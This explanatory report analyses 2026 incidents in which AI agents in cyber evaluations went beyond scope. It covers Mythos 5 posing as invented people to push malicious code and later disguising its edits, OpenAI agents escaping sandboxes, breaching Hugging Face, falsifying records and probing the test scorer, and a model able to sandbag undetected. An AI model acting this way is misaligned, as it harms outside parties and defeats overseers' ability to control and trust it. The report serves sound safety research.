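| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one connected line of activity, so the share of runs with any unsanctioned action is a better measure of propensity than the number of actions. Dividing 17 actions by 43 runs would give about 40%, nearly twice that share for Mythos 5.

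Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, but this 21% is a poor forecast of what Mythos 5 would do in another test, let alone in ordinary use. The security company Red Sky Alliance reports that AISI itself describes the figure as a count and not a rate. The runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left online, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs may therefore not be independent. Some runs also had faulty prompts, which may have made unsanctioned actions more likely.

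### The most serious case

One Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose a change and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent invented several people and posed as them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

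The agent had apparently chosen the project by mistake. It searched the internet for words related to the challenge and took an unrelated project for part of it, according to a summary reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical report on his blog. The summary's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

This attempt reached stage three on the five-stage scale. The agent noticed an opportunity, chose it and took many steps towards the harm, but the code never entered the project. The attempt is still stronger evidence than a simulated test can provide, because the messages went to real people and a real person had to refuse.

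Because the agent was mistaken about the target, its attack could have succeeded without helping it solve the challenge. The project had nothing to do with the range, so getting code into it would almost certainly not have led to the protected data, but it could have exposed the project's users to malicious code. A scorer that checked only whether the agent solved the challenge would have recorded a failure even if those users had been harmed.

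### Whether any of it succeeded

AISI called the most serious attempts unsuccessful and found no resulting real-world harm. But one action had a limited real effect when a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it in an isolated environment to see what it would do. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent briefly had full control inside that environment, where it tried to keep its access and looked for login details. It obtained nothing, and AISI found no evidence that it got any further.

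The answer to "did it succeed?" therefore depends on which outcome counts as completion.

| What counts as completion | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent deceives or misleads somebody in public | It published false statements under invented identities, but the maintainer did not give in |
| The agent's code runs on somebody else's system | Yes, briefly, in an isolated environment |
| The agent keeps its access or steals login details | It tried and failed |
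| The project accepts the malicious code | No, the maintainer refused it |
| Somebody suffers damage | AISI found none |

"Failed" is the right summary if the harm is a compromised software project. But a company would call it a security breach if an intruder's code briefly ran with full control of its computer, even if the intruder took nothing. A report that an attempt failed is hard to use unless it names the outcome the agent failed to reach.

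Although the attempts were described as "unsuccessful", the agents did complete some smaller actions that caused a nuisance. In one run, Mythos 5 created 145 public code repositories, by Chaos Labs' count. GitHub, the site where this happened, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Its staff worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

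### Why the margin was narrow

Two people prevented the worst outcomes: the maintainer read the proposed change and refused it, and the member of the public isolated the code before running it. AISI wrote that several attempts failed only narrowly, because human vigilance stopped them rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. GitHub's rules also helped, since the site does not run automatic checks on a newcomer's first contribution until a maintainer approves them, which, as Red Sky Alliance explains, gave the reviewer a chance to catch the code.

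AISI's general network monitoring did not raise the alert until three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. Stopping all the runs may have cut some attempts short, so the record doesn't show what the agents would have achieved with more time.

The maintainer's refusal is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 lacked the skill. The agent had produced working malicious code and plausible supporters for it, but failed to persuade one person. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have approved the change.

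Another test of the same model had a worse outcome. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found one in which Mythos 5 had published malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software packages. Anyone can publish a package there without a reviewer's approval. Within an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the code. These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways, but they suggest that the approval step affected the outcome more than any limit on the model's ability did.

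The agents avoided some harms by holding back. The security newsletter Risky Bulletin says in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* that AISI's technical report also describes Mythos 5 holding back from more extensive hacking in some cases.

### Hard tasks and faulty prompts

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found support for this in tests using office chores, where models took far more shortcuts when the approved route didn't work.

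The faulty prompts don't explain every case, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and still went beyond what the task allowed. Difficulty may have contributed in those runs, since an agent can fail for hours even when it has a legitimate way to finish.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who is more sceptical: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Willison also found the attacks entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing filters.

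They are right that these decisions made the attacks possible. But AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, not a stranger's software project. The permissive conditions also don't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within scope in 34 of its 35 runs, and AISI found no unsanctioned action in the 44 runs by the other five models. Something about Mythos 5 made it more likely to go out of scope, although the size of the difference is uncertain because the runs were linked.

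### What happened when researchers added a prohibition

Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had not thought it clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction, and whether it would have helped was also an open question. In August, AISI had only mixed evidence about whether the agent thought its targets were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined both questions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the most serious case in simulation. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that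 the internet was real. They then had Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, while another program simulated the results of its actions.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 (12%). They counted preparing for an attack as continuing. The absence of such a prohibition in July therefore probably mattered a good deal, but 12% is still too high to rely on an instruction alone. The rate might be lower if the prohibition came from the operator, as such rules normally would, instead of from the model's own summary.

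### Whether the agent thought the targets were real

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, the attack would be poor evidence that it was willing to harm real people.

In the recreated case, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real. It often answered no and pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file in their projects. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion should sometimes have produced errors in the other direction. The researchers interpret the pattern as "motivated reasoning", in which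 a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue its task.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it resume the task with the same information, it attacked as often as before, so a mistaken belief about the maintainer can't fully explain the attacks. The answers came from separate questioning and don't prove that the model took the harm into account while it was working. In many of the runs where it attacked, its reasoning never mentioned possible harm to real people.

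### Other models and later reviews

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts at a cyber challenge. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
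| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

As in July, Mythos 5 made far more attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 60% does not replace the earlier 21%, because AISI designed these scenarios to bring out this behaviour and started each one after repeated failure. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

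The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may partly reflect evaluation awareness. These models suspected a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the lower rates.

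Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It confirms the count of nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. The two teams shared findings, and both had a stake in the results, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI has given METR the transcripts for an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

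## An intrusion that succeeded: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

About two weeks before the AISI incident, agents in an OpenAI test broke into a real company, Hugging Face, and took data from it. Hugging Face's website hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, to measure how well its models could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, and it ran the tests with its usual cyber safeguards off.

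OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after repairing an earlier security problem. By 8 July some agents had reached the public internet, and on 10 July one of them found working login details for Hugging Face accounts. On the afternoon of 11 July an agent ran its own commands on one of the production machines that run Hugging Face's live service. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of connected machines). Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

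By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to cyber tests, and no other customer content. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Such tampering could have spread the harm to anyone who downloaded them.

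Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, a week after the agents had lost access. Staff investigating an alert on its own systems had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved.

This was a completion, stage four on the five-stage scale. The most serious attempt in AISI's tests never reached that stage. It is harder to say how the agents would have done at stage five, where the effect has to last despite defenders, because many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, before Hugging Face acted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suspect that some outside process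 ended those runs. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait.

The agents kept access to OpenAI's own systems for longer. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an internal service, without needing a program that had stayed running in the meantime. The next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had also been able to read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, inside the company.

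### Completed and unfinished acts

A single verdict of "success" hides a good deal of variation.

| What the agents tried to do | How far they got |
|---|---|
| Reach the internet from the sandbox | Completed |
| Run code on Hugging Face's production machines | Completed on 41 servers |
| Gain administrative access at Hugging Face | Completed across several clusters |
| Copy private data | Completed for four code repositories and parts of some datasets |
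| Change Hugging Face's source code | Partial: an agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product |
| Replace trusted software inside OpenAI | Partial: the swap worked, but OpenAI found no other workload that ran the substitute |
| Falsify the record of their own actions | Partial: small trials worked, but investigators saw no successful change to past records by 13 July |
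| Find a general way to fool the test's scorer | Not achieved by 13 July |

The software substitution was an attack on OpenAI and played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents tried to make a machine in the test load their version of a trusted program, which would have let them pass the test. They got the substitute into place, and it could have run automatically if OpenAI's systems had then started or restarted the right machine. The agents had done the difficult part, so the fact that the substitute never ran is poor evidence that they lacked the skill.

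The agents completed the intrusion but did not get what they wanted from it. Hugging Face thought they had come to steal the test answers, while Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores, so an evaluator looking only at those scores would have learned nothing about the harm.

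These agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, whereas Mythos 5 in the AISI test convinced itself that its target was simulated. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found that a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

### The signs in May and June

OpenAI's investigation found earlier incidents. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed online documents to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. It tried to get access and failed. By 26 May, other agents had got online. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to an internal service, and by 4 July their heavy use had made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the routes it knew about. A day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way onto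 the internet.

The agents failed on 8 May but succeeded within 18 days, so a measurement of their ability from early May would have been out of date by the end of the month. The models were still in training, and some runs rewarded them for solving tasks in unintended ways. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. The agents had also begun to leave each other messages, so one agent's discovery could help the next.

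By July there was better evidence than a failed attempt for predicting the intrusion. Agents had already succeeded in reaching the internet and taking over an internal service. It was still uncertain whether they would act against an outside company, but there were signs that they might. On 13 May an agent had used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file, and on 26 May others used such credentials to set up a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion, but that activity shows that agents would use strangers' accounts at the same company.

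An internal OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't realise that agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

This sequence looks more orderly now than it could have at the time, because OpenAI picked it out afterwards by searching millions of training and test runs with monitors it had improved using what it knew about the incident. Nobody has published how many attempts in May and June led to nothing further. If agents tried to get out of their sandboxes ten times in those two months, each attempt was a serious warning, but if they tried a hundred thousand times, the 8 May attempt was a very weak predictor of a breach in July.

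Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline that Schneier on Security quotes, but these were steps in one long campaign that succeeded. OpenAI says the agents also tried other attacks that failed, but doesn't say how many. So we can't tell from either account how often a separate attempt, like the one on 8 May, leads to an intrusion.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company tested the system on an incident it already understood. The system's value in daily use will also depend on how often it raises false alarms.

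### Two models with unequal parts

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are comparable in scale. OpenAI had trained the research model for perseverance and working with other agents, among other things.

One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on one production machine by repeating an attack that others had already worked out. It could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its requests for wider access. Other Sol agents took small amounts of private data. One used a credential it had found on the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

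We can infer little about Sol's propensity to attack from the 5%, because it is a share of the attackers. To estimate that propensity, we would need to know how many agents ran on each model, but the published total of "tens of thousands" combines all the models. The agents also had different budgets, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, but that result did not mean Sol was unable to take part in breaking into a real company. An agent passed Zero Energy only by gaining administrative control of the research network, and no Sol agent is known to have gained that kind of control at Hugging Face. If AISI had scored Sol's part in the intrusion by the same rule, it would have been another failure. Sol still ran code on a live server and copied private data,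 which a real company would count as harm.

Sol also had help at Hugging Face. Other agents had found the way in and collected credentials, so a Sol agent could contribute a single step without being able to find the whole route. On the Zero Energy range, Sol had to find every step itself. Its failures there are good evidence that it would struggle to complete an entire intrusion alone against a similar network, but much weaker evidence about what it can do as part of a group or against a company with different weaknesses.

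### How sharing changed the odds

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them reached an improvised message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Sharing matters so much because a single agent is unlikely to make every discovery an intrusion requires. Suppose an intrusion requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone then has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01^3) of making all three. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is still only about 0.07%.

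If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery. The chance that at least one of 700 agents makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%. The chance that the group makes all three is about 99.7%, even though no agent has become more skilled.

The real advantage was probably smaller, because the calculation treats the agents as independent. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and if a discovery is beyond the model, running more copies won't help. The true chance of success at each step of the Hugging Face intrusion is also unknown.

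The record of the attack fits this pattern. One agent found the login details on 10 July and posted them for the others. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, and another reproduced the result and shared it. That afternoon a third agent ran the first commands on a production machine. By then hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in, and some assigned work to the rest.

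Sharing also made possible some experiments that would have been useless to a lone agent. To learn what happened after submission, for instance, an agent had to submit its work and stop running, so only the other agents could see the result. Agents with little budget left were recruited for such experiments, sometimes under pressure from their peers, even when this would probably make them fail their own task.

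Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. They didn't test this with an experiment, and they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. Agents also got in each other's way, and one complained that another group was blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. Their judgement still seems right, because key steps in the intrusion came from different agents and each built on earlier posts.

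A success rate measured one agent at a time can therefore badly understate what a group can do. A pass@10 score doesn't correct for this, because it allows ten tries but the tenth agent starts with no knowledge of what the first nine found.

The group also seems to have affected what agents attempted. Even if OpenAI launched only 10,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 7% of them, and the real share was probably lower. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent hesitated over causing unauthorised harm to a real system, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

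The contrast between 7% and 90% exaggerates the group's influence because the agents that found the board were not a random sample. Most were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible and had already begun looking for ways around them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some agents also read the messages but declined to join.

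In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Those experiments measure what a model tries under different conditions, and they give no reason to think that it would be less able to break in if it tried.

### What the outside investigators could check

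Much of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Their account of how the agents cooperated is therefore much better supported than one based on a few striking quotations.

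Their scope was narrow, however. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how much damage the agents did, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI responded or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Readers have to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for the extent of the intrusion. OpenAI investigated from the test and Hugging Face from the breach, and both found the same stolen credentials. This supports the link between the test and the breach but doesn't confirm every figure.

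The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, too much for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had shut down. About 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more convincing ones would have been harder to detect.

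OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues write that this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to do the work.

### Cases at Anthropic and Meta

Two other developers disclosed intrusions that summer in which a mistake in the test set-up had left the agents connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs in all, found by the review that uncovered Mythos 5's package on PyPI. In these runs, Claude models that had been told they had no internet access got into the systems of three organisations using only basic methods. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target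 was real, while a newer research model stopped once it reached that conclusion.

Meta said one of its models exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test run by Irregular, which had accidentally given the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

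## How attempt rates and success rates affect each other

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was both prone to attempt attacks and good at carrying them out. If these traits usually occurred together, evaluators could estimate one from the other. Published comparisons across models show little sign that they do, but the samples are small. A model's ability also affects its measured attempt rate, and its propensity affects its measured success rate.

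### Comparisons across models

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how eight models plan and carry out crimes in a text-based simulation. The model under test controls a team of up to four characters and has an assigned goal, such as a theft, a kidnapping or a prison break. Each turn, it describes one action, a second model (the judge) gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the software draws one of them. A third model then updates the simulated world, including guards and police who try to stop the crime. Each model ran all 40 tasks three times, or 120 runs per model, and its prompt stated that this was a simulation.

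Committing the crime was not evidence of propensity, because the researchers had ordered it. So they measured how often a model did more harm than its task required, by using more force against people or destroying more property. For example, a theft requires no force or property destruction, and a robbery allows threats but not lethal force. A program scored the excess harm from the model's own descriptions of its actions.

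| Model | Turns without failure | Runs with excess harm | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.2% | 18.3% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.0% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| Doubao-1.6 | 79.9% | 17.5% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.4% | 10.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.4% | 23.3% | 35.0% |

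Tang and colleagues highlight that the two Claude models carried out each turn almost equally well but differed more than threefold in excess harm. Across all eight models, the two measures were essentially uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.02).

The two Claude models scored equally per turn, but Haiku 4.5 reached its goal more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5. The simulation's rules don't allow ordinary failure on a turn that the judge considers safe, such as watching a building, so a model that mostly takes safe steps can score well per turn without getting closer to the crime. Sonnet 4.5 may have been worse at crime than Haiku 4.5, or more cautious. Either could also help explain its low rate of excess harm, since a model has little reason to use force in a run that never reaches a confrontation.

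The share of runs that reached the goal, used as a measure of ability, has a rank correlation of about 0.33 with excess harm. With only eight models, the correlation would have to be above 0.7 to stand out clearly from chance, so the results are compatible with no relation or a fairly strong one. A higher success rate doesn't always come with more excess harm, since GPT-4.1 succeeded more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had about a third as much. Doubao-1.6 judged these runs and came first in its own ranking, although a check of its turn-by-turn verdicts found no favouritism.

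PropensityBench counts how often a model uses a forbidden tool under pressure. Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 between their twelve models' scores and ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The direction of this correlation is unclear, because the text describes it as one between ability and safety, while a figure caption describes it as one between ability and harmful choices. With twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be positive or negative under either description.

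LMArena ratings also measure the wrong ability for this purpose. A model can write answers that people like and still lack the skill to complete a harmful action it attempts, such as breaking into a server.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Two successive models from the same company allow a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and as a significant step up in cyber ability. Part of the evidence about scope comes from a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks.

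For the simulation described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, while another model simulated the results of their actions. An automated monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

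Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73, about one per 740. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test more often (9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol), but Astra still had 57% fewer flags when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown this awareness. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is important because the agents got into Hugging Face by using exposed credentials.

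| What was measured | Who measured it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Tried to get round a barrier in office work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during very hard cyber tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | UK AISI | 7% | 32% |
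| Turned known flaws into attacks (ExploitGym) | OpenAI | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Solved challenges on real products (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 15% | 38% |
| Solved the Zero Energy range | UK AISI | No runs | All 11 completed runs |

Astra was more capable than Sol in all of these tests but attempted less harm in most of them. Attempts can therefore fall as ability rises from one model to the next.

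The exception among the attempt rates came from UK AISI's simulations of the July incident. It is hard to interpret because Astra often remarked that the results were fabricated. But Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had a similar doubt about its own favourable result. Astra mentioned being tested in at least 41% of samples at high reasoning settings, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

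Instructions also had a large effect on how often Astra attacked outside targets. In an earlier set of simulations that OpenAI reports, UK AISI found that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI's claim that Astra stays in scope more often is well supported for ordinary coding and office work, but the evidence is mixed for hard cyber tasks with loosely written rules.

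### How weakness can look like restraint

A model that makes zero attempts may have failed at stage one, noticing the opportunity, and so never had to choose whether to take it.

In one OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board, where messages urged it to take improper actions such as disclosing private information. OpenAI also measured how often the models found the board, and both Sol and Astra did in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. Astra's zero therefore can't be due to failing to find the board. Without that measurement, Astra's zero would have been indistinguishable from that of a much weaker model that never found the board.

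Some tests require considerable skill before an action counts as an attempt. In the very hard cyber tasks in the table, OpenAI planted a service that the agent had no permission to attack. Breaking into it took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym tasks. A model that couldn't solve those easier tasks would probably have made few substantial attacks on the planted service, whatever its propensity. PropensityBench avoids this problem because its forbidden tool works without any inputs.

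Limiting how long a model can reason can make it look safer, just as low ability can. The agents in the Hugging Face case were more likely to probe their sandbox when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so the same model would have looked safer in a shorter test.

### How a capable model can score badly

A model's measured success rate is the share of runs in which it tries, multiplied by its success rate when it does. In Palisade's replication tests, for example, refusals cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%. Testers can exclude refusals, but if a model mostly refuses the more dangerous tasks and these are also harder, its success rate on the rest will overstate its overall ability.

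Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, can be harder to detect than a refusal because it may look exactly like inability. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag in evaluations, could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. The AI news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's assessment that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

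This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already holding back on safety-related tasks. UK AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra and found none, although subtle underperformance is harder to spot than open sabotage.

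Sandbagging can lower a score but can't raise it, so Astra's success on Zero Energy is solid evidence of ability, even if the model might sandbag in other tests. A low score, however, may reflect sandbagging rather than inability, and a developer would rely on low scores to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Giving a model too few tries can also hide its ability. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one try and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in one try and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and its tries had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. Sol evidently fails many tasks every time, so testing it with one try understated its ability by about 13 percentage points rather than 40.

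Evaluators who want to measure the limits of a model's ability have good reason to give it a large budget. But OpenAI's agents also misbehaved more when they could work for longer. An attempt rate from short runs and a success rate from long runs therefore apply to different situations, even when both are accurate.

A strong tendency to break rules can also make a model look more skilled than it is. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. A scorer that looked only at the finished library would have credited the agent with programming skill, when the agent had instead shown that it could get around the access restriction and was willing to do so.

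### Perseverance as a common cause

Even if attempt rates and success rates rose together across models, neither would necessarily cause the other. Training a model to keep going when a task is difficult could raise both.

The research model had this kind of training. OpenAI found that in the July tests, the agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to out-of-bounds methods as they continued.

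Suppose that in each round of work an agent has a 5% chance of solving its task and a 2% chance of doing something out of bounds, and that either event ends the run. If the agent gives up after five rounds, it solves the task in about 22% of runs and goes out of bounds in about 9%. If it continues for up to 50 rounds, the figures are about 70% and 28%. Both rates roughly triple, although the agent is no more skilled and no more likely to misbehave in any single round.

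OpenAI's account also contains other possible causes of the intrusion. Training sometimes rewarded out-of-bounds actions directly. For example, one agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the interface didn't allow. The agent discovered that it had more control over its machine than intended, used this to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents, and some of the July tasks may have been impossible. A record of training can't show how much of the intrusion was due to perseverance.

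Some evidence also suggests that perseverance doesn't have to lead to harm. Astra worked for many hours to solve Zero Energy, but it tried to get round barriers in office work far less often than Sol. An agent can also persevere with the approved method. In PropensityBench runs that ended with the forbidden tool, OpenAI's o3 had tried the approved tool 3.9 times on average, compared with 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 had the lowest rate of harmful choices. But this kind of perseverance doesn't guarantee restraint, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.3 tries and still chose the forbidden tool in 66.5% of tasks.

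Researchers could separate these causes by training four copies of one model on the same tasks. They would reward two copies for continuing after a failure, and train the other two the same way but without this reward. In each pair, they would reward one copy for out-of-bounds solutions and penalise the other for them. They would need to train each version several times, because a single run might give an unusual result.

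The researchers would then test every copy in a secure sandbox on both solvable and impossible tasks, once for a fixed number of rounds and once with the copy free to stop when it chose. Results on the solvable tasks would show whether the training had also changed the copies' skill. If perseverance matters only because it gives an agent more time, the persevering copies should misbehave more often per run when they are free to stop, but no more often in any given round. A higher rate per round would mean that the training had also changed how readily the agent goes out of bounds. If attempts rose only in the copies that had earned rewards for out-of-bounds solutions, perseverance would not be the main cause.

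Half of the test runs could also include an accepted way to report that a task is stuck. Adding this option sharply reduced shortcuts in the office-chore tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. If it worked as well for the persevering copies, developers might be able to keep most of the benefit of perseverance without most of the extra attempts.

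## Combining attempt rates and success rates in one judgement

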